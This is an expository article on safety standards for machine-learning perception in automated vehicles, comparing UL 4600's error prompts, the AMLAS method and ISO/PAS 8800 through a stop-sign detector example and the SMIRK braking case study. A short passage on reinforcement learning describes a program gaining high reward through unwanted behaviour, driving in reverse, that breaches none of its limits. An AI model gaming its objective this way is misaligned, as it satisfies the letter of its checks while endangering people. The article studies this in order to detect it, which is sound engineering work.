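| Gaps or bias in the training data | 8.5.3.2 | Performs badly in fog, or on signs that are dirty, leaning or unfamiliar | 2, 6 |
| Right answers for the wrong reasons | 8.5 | Recognizes the pole or the junction instead of the sign | None of the eight |
| Wrong motion or prediction | 8.1 | Does not apply, because the detector reports no speeds; see the object database | 5 |
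| Misleading confidence | 8.1 | Gives a wrong label a high confidence score | 6 |
| Late results | 8.1 | Reports a sign after the last point at which the car could brake | 7 |
| Errors that occur together | 8.1 | Misses a sign in fog that also blinds the other sensors | 2 |
| Hardware and software faults | Scope statement | Changes a label because of a flipped bit | 8 |

The ontology determines whether output 5, the stop sign on the lorry, counts as an error. If the ontology has only the entry "stop sign", the output is correct. An engineer who has seen the railway distinction between the train's own track and other tracks may add a similar one for roads, between signs that apply to the car's lane and signs that do not. The output is then an error, and the original reference was incomplete, as it was in Smith and colleagues' example of the removed lane markings.

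The prompt on motion also leads to output 5. The detector reports no speeds, so the engineer can reasonably write "does not apply". But the object database does track movement, and the engineer's reason has to mention that. Someone may then ask what the database does with a stop sign travelling at 80 km/h, a question that "not applicable" without a reason would not have prompted.

For Output 6, the developers may exclude foreign signs from the operating domain, but they still have to explain why the car will not meet one, or what it will do if it does. Keeping the car within the country would be a sensible start, but the car could still meet a foreign-style sign in a private car park.

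The confidence score makes output 6 worse because later checks may rely on it. In Haxthausen and colleagues' design, the train enters normal autonomous operation only if its confidence in its position is above a minimum. If that confidence were wrongly high, the check would fail to slow the train when it should. Similarly, an object database that ignores low-confidence detections would still accept the foreign sign's wrong label.

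None of the entries includes a threshold for how large an error must be to matter. A sign placed 0.1 m from its true position falls under the same entry as one placed 1.5 m away, and developers have to set the limit themselves.

### What a confusion matrix leaves out

ML engineers often summarize test results in a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the component gave each label to each kind of object. For a stop-sign detector, it would show how many images with a sign produced a detection and how many without one produced a false alarm.

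On ordinary test images, a matrix would count outputs 1, 2 and 3 as errors. Because it counts each frame separately, it would not distinguish the single miss in output 1 from the consecutive misses in output 2. It would count outputs 4, 5 and 7 as correct because their labels are right. Outputs 6 and 8 would appear only if the test included a foreign sign or a hardware fault.

The distance at which a detector finds a sign can matter more than how often it finds it. Suppose a car needs 45 m to stop and its camera takes one picture per metre over the last 100 m before a sign. One detector finds the sign only in the 40 most distant pictures, and another only in the 40 nearest. Each has 40 detections and 60 misses, so their confusion matrices are identical. The first detector gives the car 100 m to stop, which is ample if the database retains the sign. The second gives it only 40 m, so the car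 runs past the line. This problem applies to any vehicle that approaches what it has to detect.

*Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) makes this argument for trains and rejects a simple false negative rate. It proposes measuring the distance by which a system has detected a given percentage of obstacles, and its false positives per hour. An engineer could use the same measure for stop signs as one of the "other relevant metrics" under clause 8.4.1. The measure would also reveal output 7 if testers recorded the car's position when the result arrived rather than when the camera took the picture.

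### Edge cases and unknowns

Many of the prompts concern edge cases, rare situations that ordinary testing may never include, such as black tyre treads on new black asphalt. A team could drive for months without meeting this one. Once somebody has written it down, it changes from an unexpected condition to an expected one, in Smith and colleagues' terms, and every later team can collect suitable images or arrange a test.

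That informs the engineers but doesn't change the ML component. In an interview about ISO 21448, UL Solutions, a company that sells safety assessments, distinguished what engineers do not know from what the vehicle does not know. After an engineer reads the prompt about tyre treads, the detector is still as likely to miss them as before. A good entry therefore needs evidence of a change, such as new training images or a second sensor, or evidence that the component already handles the case, not just a note that the team considered it.

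The lists also cannot include problems that nobody has thought of. UL describes them as non-exhaustive, expects teams to add their own entries, and calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The remedy is to keep adding prompts as experience accumulates, and The Robot Report notes that the section on assessment includes feedback on the prompts, so users can help improve them. In 2020, UL expected to update the standard about once a year, according to Mobility Engineering. But the third edition is now more than three and a half years old, so teams cannot rely on the published lists to include recent surprises and need to keep their own.

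### Box-ticking and overlap

A document of nearly 300 pages encourages box-ticking. A team short of time could write "covered by testing" beside each prompt and produce a safety case that looks complete. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people who complain about the standard's length misunderstand it, because "you only have to do the stuff that matters". His reply addresses the workload better than the box-ticking, because a careless team will also be careless in deciding what matters.

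The independent assessor is the better safeguard. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, according to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A safety case that addressed every item only superficially might well have passed. Since the second edition, the assessor has also had to examine the technical content, which Koopman describes as a more substantive role. For example, an assessor can now reject the claim that fog is "covered by testing" if the tests included no fog.

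The safeguard is limited because the assessor may work for the developer, though at arm's length. The assessment report describes how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal the safety case, and the developer need not publish either document. People outside the company may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer compiled the list thoughtfully or mechanically.

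A thoughtful list also does not establish that the risk is acceptable. Haxthausen and colleagues judged their design certifiable for freight trains, metros and trams, largely because each perception function has two channels, one with ML and one without, but they left the calculation of the remaining risk for later. The 2023 risk assessment of freight trains, which builds on an earlier qualitative evaluation under UL 4600, did calculate it. It found that a system relying on cameras alone is adequately safe only with at least three independent detection modules. An engineer could therefore complete the list for a camera-only system with two such modules, and the system would still not be adequately safe.

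Another objection is that the lists are not a taxonomy, because their entries overlap. In the table above, output 6 appears in four rows and output 2 in three. This overlap is harmless for finding errors and often useful, because it gives an engineer more than one chance to notice an error. An engineer who does not think of foreign signs under "objects outside the ontology" may think of them when reviewing the training data. Output 5 is easy to miss, but less so because two entries lead to it.

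Overlap does cause trouble when engineers add up risks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites prompt 6.1.1.3.a, graded highly recommended, under which developers sum the risks of the whole product. If they estimate the risk from foreign signs separately in four rows and add the rows, they count it four times. The total would err on the side of caution, but the team could spend money on foreign signs that would do more good elsewhere. They could also leave the risk out, if the people responsible for each row assume that someone else has dealt with it. Engineers can avoid both mistakes by using the overlapping list to search for hazards, then giving each hazardous event a single entry and a single owner before adding up the risks.

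## Set limits on each kind of error (AMLAS)

AMLAS, the University of York method, is mainly about setting limits on errors. UL 4600's prompts cover the possibility that a detector puts a sign in the wrong place, but they don't give the distance at which that error endangers the car. AMLAS has no catalogue of errors. Engineers start from the system's hazards and derive numerical requirements for the component's outputs, and an error matters when it breaches one of them.

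### From a hazard to a number

AMLAS first requires the system's safety assessment to describe, as concrete failure conditions, how the component's output could contribute to each hazard. Engineers then allocate a safety requirement to the component without mentioning any technology, so the same requirement could also apply to a component built without ML. In one example, when a car is 50 m from a pedestrian crossing, the component has to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

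Next, engineers translate this into quantities they can measure on a trained model. In the example, the model must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the actual position in each frame and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. These are performance requirements, and robustness requirements give the conditions under which the model must meet them, such as a range of lighting or any pose the pedestrian might take. AMLAS requires both kinds, but only for outputs that the safety assessment has identified as relevant to safety.

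This translation can lose some of the intended meaning. For example, "in their correct position" has become a tolerance of 5 pixels, which covers more road at 50 m than at 10 m. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the requirements state a "semantic gap", and they concede that a complete set of requirements is very hard to write for an open environment. Engineers therefore have to justify the translation in writing and validate it, usually through expert review or simulation. Simulation seems the stronger check if the simulated component makes as many errors as the requirements allow, because engineers can then see whether those errors are harmless.

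Some requirements limit the rate of errors, and others limit the error in each output. Under an accuracy requirement of 0.93, output 1, the sign missed in one frame, counts toward the permitted errors but does not breach the requirement by itself. A position limit of 1.2 m applies to each output, so output 4, the sign placed 1.5 m from its true position, breaches it.

### Three limits for stop signs

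The stop-sign limits come from a worked example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which Hawkins (2025) wrote for BSI, the British standards body. The example uses some vocabulary from ISO/PAS 8800 but largely follows the steps of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues use the same case.

For missed signs, the vehicle's safety analysts decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use the number of stop signs a car meets in that distance to work out the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The system's architect uses the frame rate and the design of the decision component to determine how many frames the car must detect each sign in. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how early those detections have to come. The machine-learning component must therefore correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned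 path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 m.

Hawkins gives no figures for the intermediate steps, so readers cannot check that 95% follows from them. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 m in about six seconds. At 10 frames a second, that is about 60 frames, so the limit allows three missed frames per sign. This seems harmless, but a detector could also reach 95% overall by missing one sign in 20 in every frame.

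The position limit is 1.2 m, because a car that misplaces a sign on a complicated road may obey a sign meant for other traffic. The limit has no percentage, so a single sign placed 1.5 m from its true position breaches it. This makes the requirement very hard to demonstrate for a learned component, and a team would probably have to add an acceptable rate of breaches.

### The limit on false detections

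The wording of the remaining limit is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign on the planned path, Hawkins writes, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this allows false detections in up to 99% of frames, which nobody can have intended. An engineer might also take "probability" to mean the detector's confidence score, which would allow false detections in any number of frames as long as the score stayed at or below 99%. The most sensible reading is that in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign, the component must report none. Paterson and colleagues state the limit as a false-detection probability of less than 1% per frame, which is equivalent.

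Even this version of the limit is loose. At 10 frames a second, false detections in 1% of frames average one every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so the limit makes sense only if a later part of the system discards isolated detections.

Suppose the decision component acts only on three detections in a row. If false detections were independent, the chance of false detections in any three consecutive frames would be one in a million. At 36,000 frames an hour, the car would brake for a nonexistent sign about once every 28 hours of driving. It would probably happen more often in practice, because a tree that looks like a stop sign in one frame is likely to look like one in the next. Hawkins mentions another possible filter, which uses the car's satellite position to estimate how likely a stop sign is at that spot. Whichever filter a team chooses,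 its safety case has to include evidence that the filter works, because a 1% limit would be unsafe without the filter.

### One score for three limits

Hawkins then replaces the three limits with a single performance requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

The detector gives each box it draws a confidence score. Testers compare each box with the one a human drew around the same sign. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover together, a ratio called *intersection over union* (IoU). It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A box counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen minimum, often 0.5. *Precision* is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the detector finds. If testers lower the confidence a box needs to count as reported, recall rises and precision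 usually falls. They plot precision against recall for every confidence setting, and the area under the curve is the *average precision* (AP):

AP = ∫ *p*(*r*) d*r*, from *r* = 0 to 1,

where *p*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. The *mean* average precision is the mean of this figure over all the classes of object. With stop signs as the only class, the two are the same.

A detector can score well and still breach any of the three limits. In an invented example, testers run three detectors on 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without, using a minimum IoU of 0.5.

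| Detector | Signs found | False detections | Signs placed 1.5 m off | Average precision | Limit breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 910 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | Detection in 95% of frames |
| B | 990 | 30 | 0 | About 0.96 | False detections in less than 1% of frames |
| C | 990 | 0 | 30 | 0.99 | Position within 1.2 m |

All three detectors pass. For detector A, precision is perfect up to a recall of 0.91, where the curve ends, so the area under it is 0.91. A requirement of 0.90 cannot ensure detection in 95% of frames, because a detector that finds only 90% of signs, with no false detections, scores exactly 0.90. For detector B, the table assumes that false detections have the same spread of confidence scores as correct ones, which keeps precision at about 0.97 throughout. If the false detections all had lower confidence scores than the correct ones, they would not reduce the area, but the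 car would still act on any that its confidence setting allowed.

Detector C passes because IoU measures overlap in the image, not distance on the road. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from its apparent size. If the detector draws a box 3.6% too narrow and 3.6% too short around a sign 40 m away, the car will place the sign at 41.5 m. The IoU is still 0.93, far above the minimum of 0.5. A box at that minimum could put the sign more than 16 m too far away. Other sensors might correct the distance, but the 1.2 m limit applies to the detector's own output.

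Hawkins recognizes that engineers need to understand how a composite score reflects the measures that go into it, and offers two safeguards. First, engineers have to justify the threshold by showing that a model that meets it also satisfies all three limits. For position, they calculate distances from the video images and show that any box whose IoU is too low to meet the score requirement also breaks the distance limit. As written, this test shows only that boxes that fail the score requirement deserve to fail. Safety requires the converse, that every box that breaks the 1.2 m distance limit also fails the score requirement, and detector C's boxes would not meet that condition.

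The other safeguard applies when several candidate models pass. The team plots their performance and picks a *Pareto optimal* model, one for which no other candidate misses fewer signs without making more false detections, or the reverse. Hawkins describes plotting the score itself, which would not show the trade-off. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting the candidates against the limits on missed signs and on false detections. That plot would reveal the problems with detectors A and B, but not with C, because neither axis shows position.

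Anyone who draws that plot has already measured two of the three limits separately. It would be simpler to test all three directly and use mean average precision only to compare models during development. This would also agree better with AMLAS, which warns that teams who rely too heavily on one measure are likely to build systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

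### How much fog the detector can take

The stop-sign example also has a robustness requirement. The score of 0.90 has to hold across ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are partly hidden or damaged. Each of these six features has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. The developers need images of every viable combination. Where real images are scarce, they can add rain or fog to existing ones.

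Hawkins reports a test that adds artificial haze to images until the score drops below 0.90, which happens beyond a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues, who present the same curve as an illustration, say that it supports the robustness argument only if 0.5 exceeds the haze levels expected in normal operation. The test is also meant to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A score of 0.90 cannot show that unless someone has tested drivers on comparable images.

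If the detector fails in fog that the operating domain allows, as in output 2, the team can collect more foggy images and retrain it. The team can also renegotiate the system's requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain density of fog, an option Hawkins mentions. This second option doesn't improve the detector, so the car needs a reliable way to recognize fog that is too dense and to stop safely.

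### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed public test of these ideas. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Radar detects an object on a collision course, and an ML component decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They limited the operating domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

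The hazard analysis produced two categories. In a *missed pedestrian*, the system fails to brake for a pedestrian. This could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. In *ghost braking*, the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, and the driver can do nothing about it. The team turned these categories into performance requirements on correct detections, misses, false positives, runs of misses, position and speed.

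Borg and colleagues took some of the limits from sources other than the hazard analysis. They took the safety requirement of 93% correct detections from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that figure in simulation. They adapted other limits from earlier research. AMLAS allows this if the team can justify the numbers, but the guidance gave 93% only as an illustration.

The table shows the independent test results for the pedestrian detector alone and with an added check for unfamiliar images. The check uses an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs images poorly when they differ from its training data, so the system rejects any image with a large reconstruction error.

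| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |
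| Average precision within 80 m | None | 0.9945 | 0.988 |

The detector alone had an average precision above 0.99, but it produced twice as many false positives as the limit allowed, and four times as many on the developers' own test images. Adding the check brought false positives well below the limit but lowered average precision. A team choosing by average precision would have picked the detector alone, which exceeded the false-positive limit.

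The check also made the system miss more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system still met every requirement, but this is doubtful for the limit on repeated misses. Under that requirement, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may include more than one frame in which the component misses the pedestrian. The test allowed 3%, so the observed 2.3% passed the test but breaches the requirement as written.

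On average, the system met the 7% limit on misses within 50 m, but it did not meet it for every kind of pedestrian. The test images showed three pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. According to the breakdown by group, the check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. He appears in about a third of the images at that range, so the system missed him in roughly 8% of the close images that showed him. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, which was true before they added the check. Construction workers can be expected in the road, but none of the training images showed anyone in their clothes, so the check presumably treated him as unfamiliar.

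False positives also need careful interpretation, because the count includes real pedestrians with badly drawn boxes. A detection counts as false if its IoU is below 0.5, even when braking would be right. Most of the false positives that remained after the check were distant children, for whom a few pixels make a large difference to the overlap. The rate therefore overstates the risk of ghost braking. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, within the limit of 50 cm.

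Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones. The system braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. The ML component recognized each pedestrian in the first possible frame, but the car still hit two of them, who had started 15 m and 20 m away, too close for the car to stop. A component can therefore stay within all its limits while the system fails to prevent harm.

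### Errors that remain in operation

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement before deployment. People sufficiently independent of the developers carry it out, using data the developers have not seen. Under AMLAS, this data should include unusual but realistic combinations that could make the model fail, such as fog, rain, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. A model that passes will still make mistakes, so the last stage of AMLAS deals with how the rest of the system handles them.

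The main record for this is the *erroneous behaviour log*. Engineers use test results to predict what kinds of wrong output the model will produce, and log them so that designers can plan a response. The log also covers bad inputs, which may come from sensor noise, other components or deliberate attacks. Once the system is running, it monitors the model's outputs and internal states, and any erroneous behaviour it identifies goes into the log too.

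Hawkins and colleagues give examples of suitable responses. Pedestrians do not vanish, so if a detector misses one for a few frames, the car can ignore the gap. A system can also use the result the detector gives in most of a series of frames, which compensates for a model that is right only 80% of the time. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

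The safety case then has to claim that monitoring will identify any erroneous behaviour that could violate a safety requirement, and that the system will respond acceptably. The first claim is very hard to support because a car on the road has no human labels to compare its detections with. It can recognize an error only indirectly, for instance when a pedestrian disappears between frames or two sensors disagree. If the detector steadily reports a tree as a stop sign, there might be no such clue.

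To handle inputs from outside the expected environment, engineers record the assumptions they made during development, and the system checks during operation that they still hold. If developers trained a pedestrian detector for daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Recognizing that a sign is foreign, as in output 6, is harder than measuring light and would require a statistical comparison with the training data. SMIRK's autoencoder makes such a comparison, but this can go wrong, as its treatment of the construction worker shows.

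In their 2025 account of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues replaced this stage's erroneous behaviour log with a log of deployment assumptions, which covers the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs that the model is likely to receive. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely. The engineers therefore repeat their tests on that computer to show that the detector still meets all three limits.

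The newer version also distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. *Online* monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements while the system runs. *Offline* monitoring looks for changes that call the requirements themselves into question. Paterson and colleagues cite a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Applying AMLAS to it revealed, during deployment, hazardous conditions that the design stages had not identified. In one, the system correctly classifies a case as positive but marks too little of the tissue on its map, an output that would still meet a requirement on classification alone.

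Offline monitoring is a good addition, but removing the list of predicted errors seems a step back. Designers need to know what mistakes to expect before they can decide how many frames to combine or when to switch to a backup. A team using the newer version would benefit from keeping the old log alongside the new one.

### Limits on sequences of actions

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program chooses a series of actions, and a single action is hard to classify as safe or unsafe in isolation. Engineers therefore set limits on whole sequences of behaviour, and they must also record sequences in the erroneous behaviour log.

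The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 500 random trials, it reached the destination 60.8% of the time, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of missions. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two of its requirements in this situation and that the team should return to an earlier stage.

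The success rate of 60.8% in 500 random trials has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the reported result of 15.5 steps is an average. Many missions could have taken 30 or 40 steps if others were short. To test the requirement as written, the team would have to count the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

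Programs of this kind can also earn a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Imrie and colleagues imagine that the vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. It might still arrive on time, avoid the obstacle and stay out of the unsafe zones, so driving in reverse would not breach any of the three limits. Imrie and colleagues therefore propose watching for such behaviour when testing the vehicle as part of the whole delivery system.

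## Trace each error to its cause (ISO/PAS 8800)

When a detector breaches one of its limits, engineers still have to find the cause. A wrong label could come from a gap in the training data or from a damaged memory chip, and adding training data would not fix the chip. ISO/PAS 8800 sorts errors by cause, which determines which of two older standards provides the remedy.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

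ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which come from random hardware failures and from *systematic faults*, meaning mistakes people made in the design or the software. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives a flipped memory bit and a software deadlock as examples. Manufacturers have well-tried remedies for such faults, including error-correcting memory, timers that detect a frozen program, and duplicate parts.

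ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken. For example, Fu and colleagues describe an automated car that was turning right at a T-junction. It detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, so the human driver had to take over.

ISO 26262 fits such cases poorly. Werling, Faller and colleagues point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025) that engineers who use the standard start from a description of the car's functions and look only for departures from it. If nobody wrote that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at speed does not count as a malfunction. The standard also requires engineers to resolve every error they find. No perception system can meet that requirement, because any detector will occasionally miss a pedestrian in a new combination of conditions.

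The pothole case is an insufficiency of *specification* because the description is incomplete. The missed pedestrian is an insufficiency of *performance* because the component cannot do everything the description requires. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that both types can occur in the whole vehicle or in a single element, such as a sign detector.

Functional insufficiencies seem to be a more common problem in automated cars than faults. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 "disengagements" from 2021, occasions when test cars in California left automated mode. Insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did. The ratio is rough, since some companies described the causes vaguely and a disengagement is not an accident, but the reports would have to be badly skewed for faults to be the more common cause.

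### The terms in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to AI. According to ISO's listing, it covers unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements. For malfunctions, it adapts ISO 26262. In the August 2024 draft, the adapted parts are 4 (system development), 6 (software development) and 8 (supporting processes). For insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 and adds a model of their causes. It also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance.

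The classification is in clause 6.7, whose three parts cover a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and classes of error by their impact on safety. ISO sells the full text for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview shows only the clause's headings and omits the definitions, so the accounts of the terms below are second-hand.

A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into unsafe behaviour. Fu and colleagues describe triggering conditions as external factors, such as weather, glare or unusual road users. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes them as inputs that uncover an insufficiency in the model. The difference matters because condensation on the camera can produce the same image as fog on the road, and engineers who search only weather records for triggering conditions would overlook the condensation.

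An *output insufficiency* is a wrong output that results from a functional insufficiency. Fu and colleagues' examples are a missed object, a "ghost" object and a wrong prediction of someone's path.

*AI error* is the broadest term. Hawkins uses it for errors caused by functional insufficiencies, random hardware failures or systematic faults in the platform that runs the model. A sign missed in fog and a label changed by a flipped bit are both AI errors, but only the missed sign is an output insufficiency. A safety case should quote ISO's definitions from the full text, because these paraphrases may differ in detail.

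Hawkins also restates requirements that help separate the root causes. Under these requirements, engineers must follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". The word "classic" presumably separates ordinary design and programming mistakes from the shortcomings of a trained model, which are also systematic in the sense that the same image produces the same error every time.

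Less is public about the classification by safety impact. Hawkins restates a requirement to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors", which suggests that the classification separates errors that can contribute to a breach of a safety requirement from those that cannot. Output 1, the sign missed in a single frame, would probably count as harmless if the object database makes up for the missed detection.

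### The causal chain

Burton's paper is the best public guide to the chain. According to AcademicJobs' profile *Simon Burton*, he leads the ISO working group on AI safety for road vehicles and led the development of ISO/PAS 8800. The paper appeared almost three years before the specification, so the two may differ.

Burton adapts the sequence of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues. A cause, such as limited training data or an unsuitable model architecture, leaves the model with an insufficiency. When a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, the model produces an erroneous output. Post-processing may then suppress or correct that output, for instance by comparing it with a second calculation. If it does not, and an unsafe action can follow, Burton counts the result as a safety-related failure.

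Suppose the chain for Output 2, the sign missed in every frame because of fog, starts with developers collecting too few foggy images. The trained model's insufficiency is then that it cannot find signs in dense fog. The triggering condition occurs when the car drives into fog that its operating domain allows. The detector reports no sign in any frame. The object database can bridge a short gap between detections, but here it has no detection to start from. The decision component therefore receives no information about the sign, and the car enters the junction without braking.

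In output 8, the cause might be a particle of radiation that strikes a memory cell and flips one bit. The model has no relevant insufficiency, and the error doesn't depend on road conditions. Once the detector uses the damaged number, it outputs a wrong label. If the bit belonged to an intermediate result for one frame, later frames can outvote the wrong label. If it belonged to one of the model's stored weights, the number stays wrong until someone reloads the model, and the detector may mislabel the sign in every frame.

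The two causes call for different measures:

| Measure | Output 2: sign missed in fog | Output 8: flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | No effect | Corrects the flipped bit |
| Second computer running the same model | Misses the same sign | Disagrees and reveals the fault |
| More foggy training images | May remove the insufficiency | No effect |
| Keeping the car out of dense fog | Avoids the trigger | No effect |
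| Digital map of stop signs | Reveals the missing sign | Reveals the wrong label |

Error-correcting memory and a duplicate computer are typical measures under ISO 26262. More training data and a narrower operating domain fall under ISO 21448 and its extension in ISO/PAS 8800. A map helps with both outputs because it shares neither the model nor its memory. Fu and colleagues found some support for this kind of diversity when they ran three different driving systems through the same simulated scenario. Their results suggest that switching to another system, possibly a less advanced one, could mitigate the insufficiencies of even an advanced system. However, the simulated car did not act on the systems' decisions, so the experiment does not show that switching would have avoided a crash.

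Engineers can often identify the cause of an error by running the recorded image through a copy of the detector on working hardware. If the error recurs, a hardware fault probably didn't cause it, but a programming mistake still could have. To rule that out, they need to run the same model on separately written software.

Sometimes the cause fits both standards. For example, a bug in a data-preparation script might delete the foggy images that the developers had collected. The bug is a systematic fault, but it leaves the model with the same functional insufficiency as if the developers had never collected the images. The team should fix the script under ISO 26262 and retest the model in fog under ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues warn that the overlap between the standards creates duplicate work and may leave gaps in responsibility. They prefer a single framework but agree that faults and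 performance problems need different measures.

### Same hazard, different obligations

The cause of an error can determine whether anyone has to examine it closely. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, controllability and exposure (how often the situation arises). They combine these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

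*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something. The paper rates severity and controllability at 2 on scales that run to 3. Because exposure is low, the ISO 26262 rating is QM. ISO 21448 does not use exposure at this stage, and it requires engineers to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

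A wrong offer of hands-off driving may therefore need no special safety measures if a fault causes it, but may need a further risk assessment if an insufficiency does. This difference makes sense because a random fault would have to occur just as the car passed that stretch of road, while an insufficiency could cause the error in every car that passed. Abbaspour and colleagues mainly want to stop teams from assuming that a component rated QM can be left out of the ISO 21448 analysis.

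### How often the trigger occurs

Burton also expresses safety as a contract. Let *A*(*i*) mean that input *i* meets the assumptions about the operating domain, and let *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) mean that the system's output for that input meets its guarantees. A guarantee can allow some deviation from the ground truth. Ideally, *G* would hold for every input for which *A* holds. Since nobody can prove this for a realistic system, engineers settle for a probability:

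P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion. They estimate the probability from tests, and the estimate depends on how often each triggering condition appears in them.

Suppose a detector meets its guarantees in 99.9% of clear frames but only 60% of foggy ones, and the acceptance criterion is 99.7%. If fog makes up 0.1% of the test frames, the detector scores 99.86% and passes. If fog makes up 1% of real driving, the true figure is 99.50% and the detector should have failed. These numbers are invented, but Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs on real roads, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

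Even if the average is correct, the detector may still miss some signs in every frame. Burton therefore suggests further guarantees, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an equal distribution of errors across classes of input. He also wants evidence about the model's known insufficiencies, because testing the whole system is not enough on its own.

### When the output is a number

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge (the percentage of its capacity that remains) from its voltage, current and temperature. The output error is the difference between the estimate and the true charge. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging. The battery may then overheat and, in the worst hazard the paper identifies, release gas into the passenger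 compartment.

They treat the estimator as a sensor and borrow the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors. The signal may go out of range, have a constant offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. Engineers can detect the last two only by examining a series of outputs.

In the proposed design, a simple monitor without AI checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 isn't needed because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. If the monitor cannot catch every failure mode, the network must itself meet some safety requirements.

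Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network responds to corrupted inputs. They took data from a battery's discharge and forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 from the start. They repeated this for each input and for 62 of the 64 bits in each number. For every run, they compared the network's estimates with those it made from clean data and calculated the root mean square difference:

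RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² ),

where *c*ₖ is the estimate from corrupted data, *o*ₖ the estimate from the original data, and *n* the number of estimates. Faults in the voltage caused the largest differences, followed by current and then temperature. Setting a bit to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, yet it changed the estimates least. The size of an input error is therefore a poor guide to the size of the output error.

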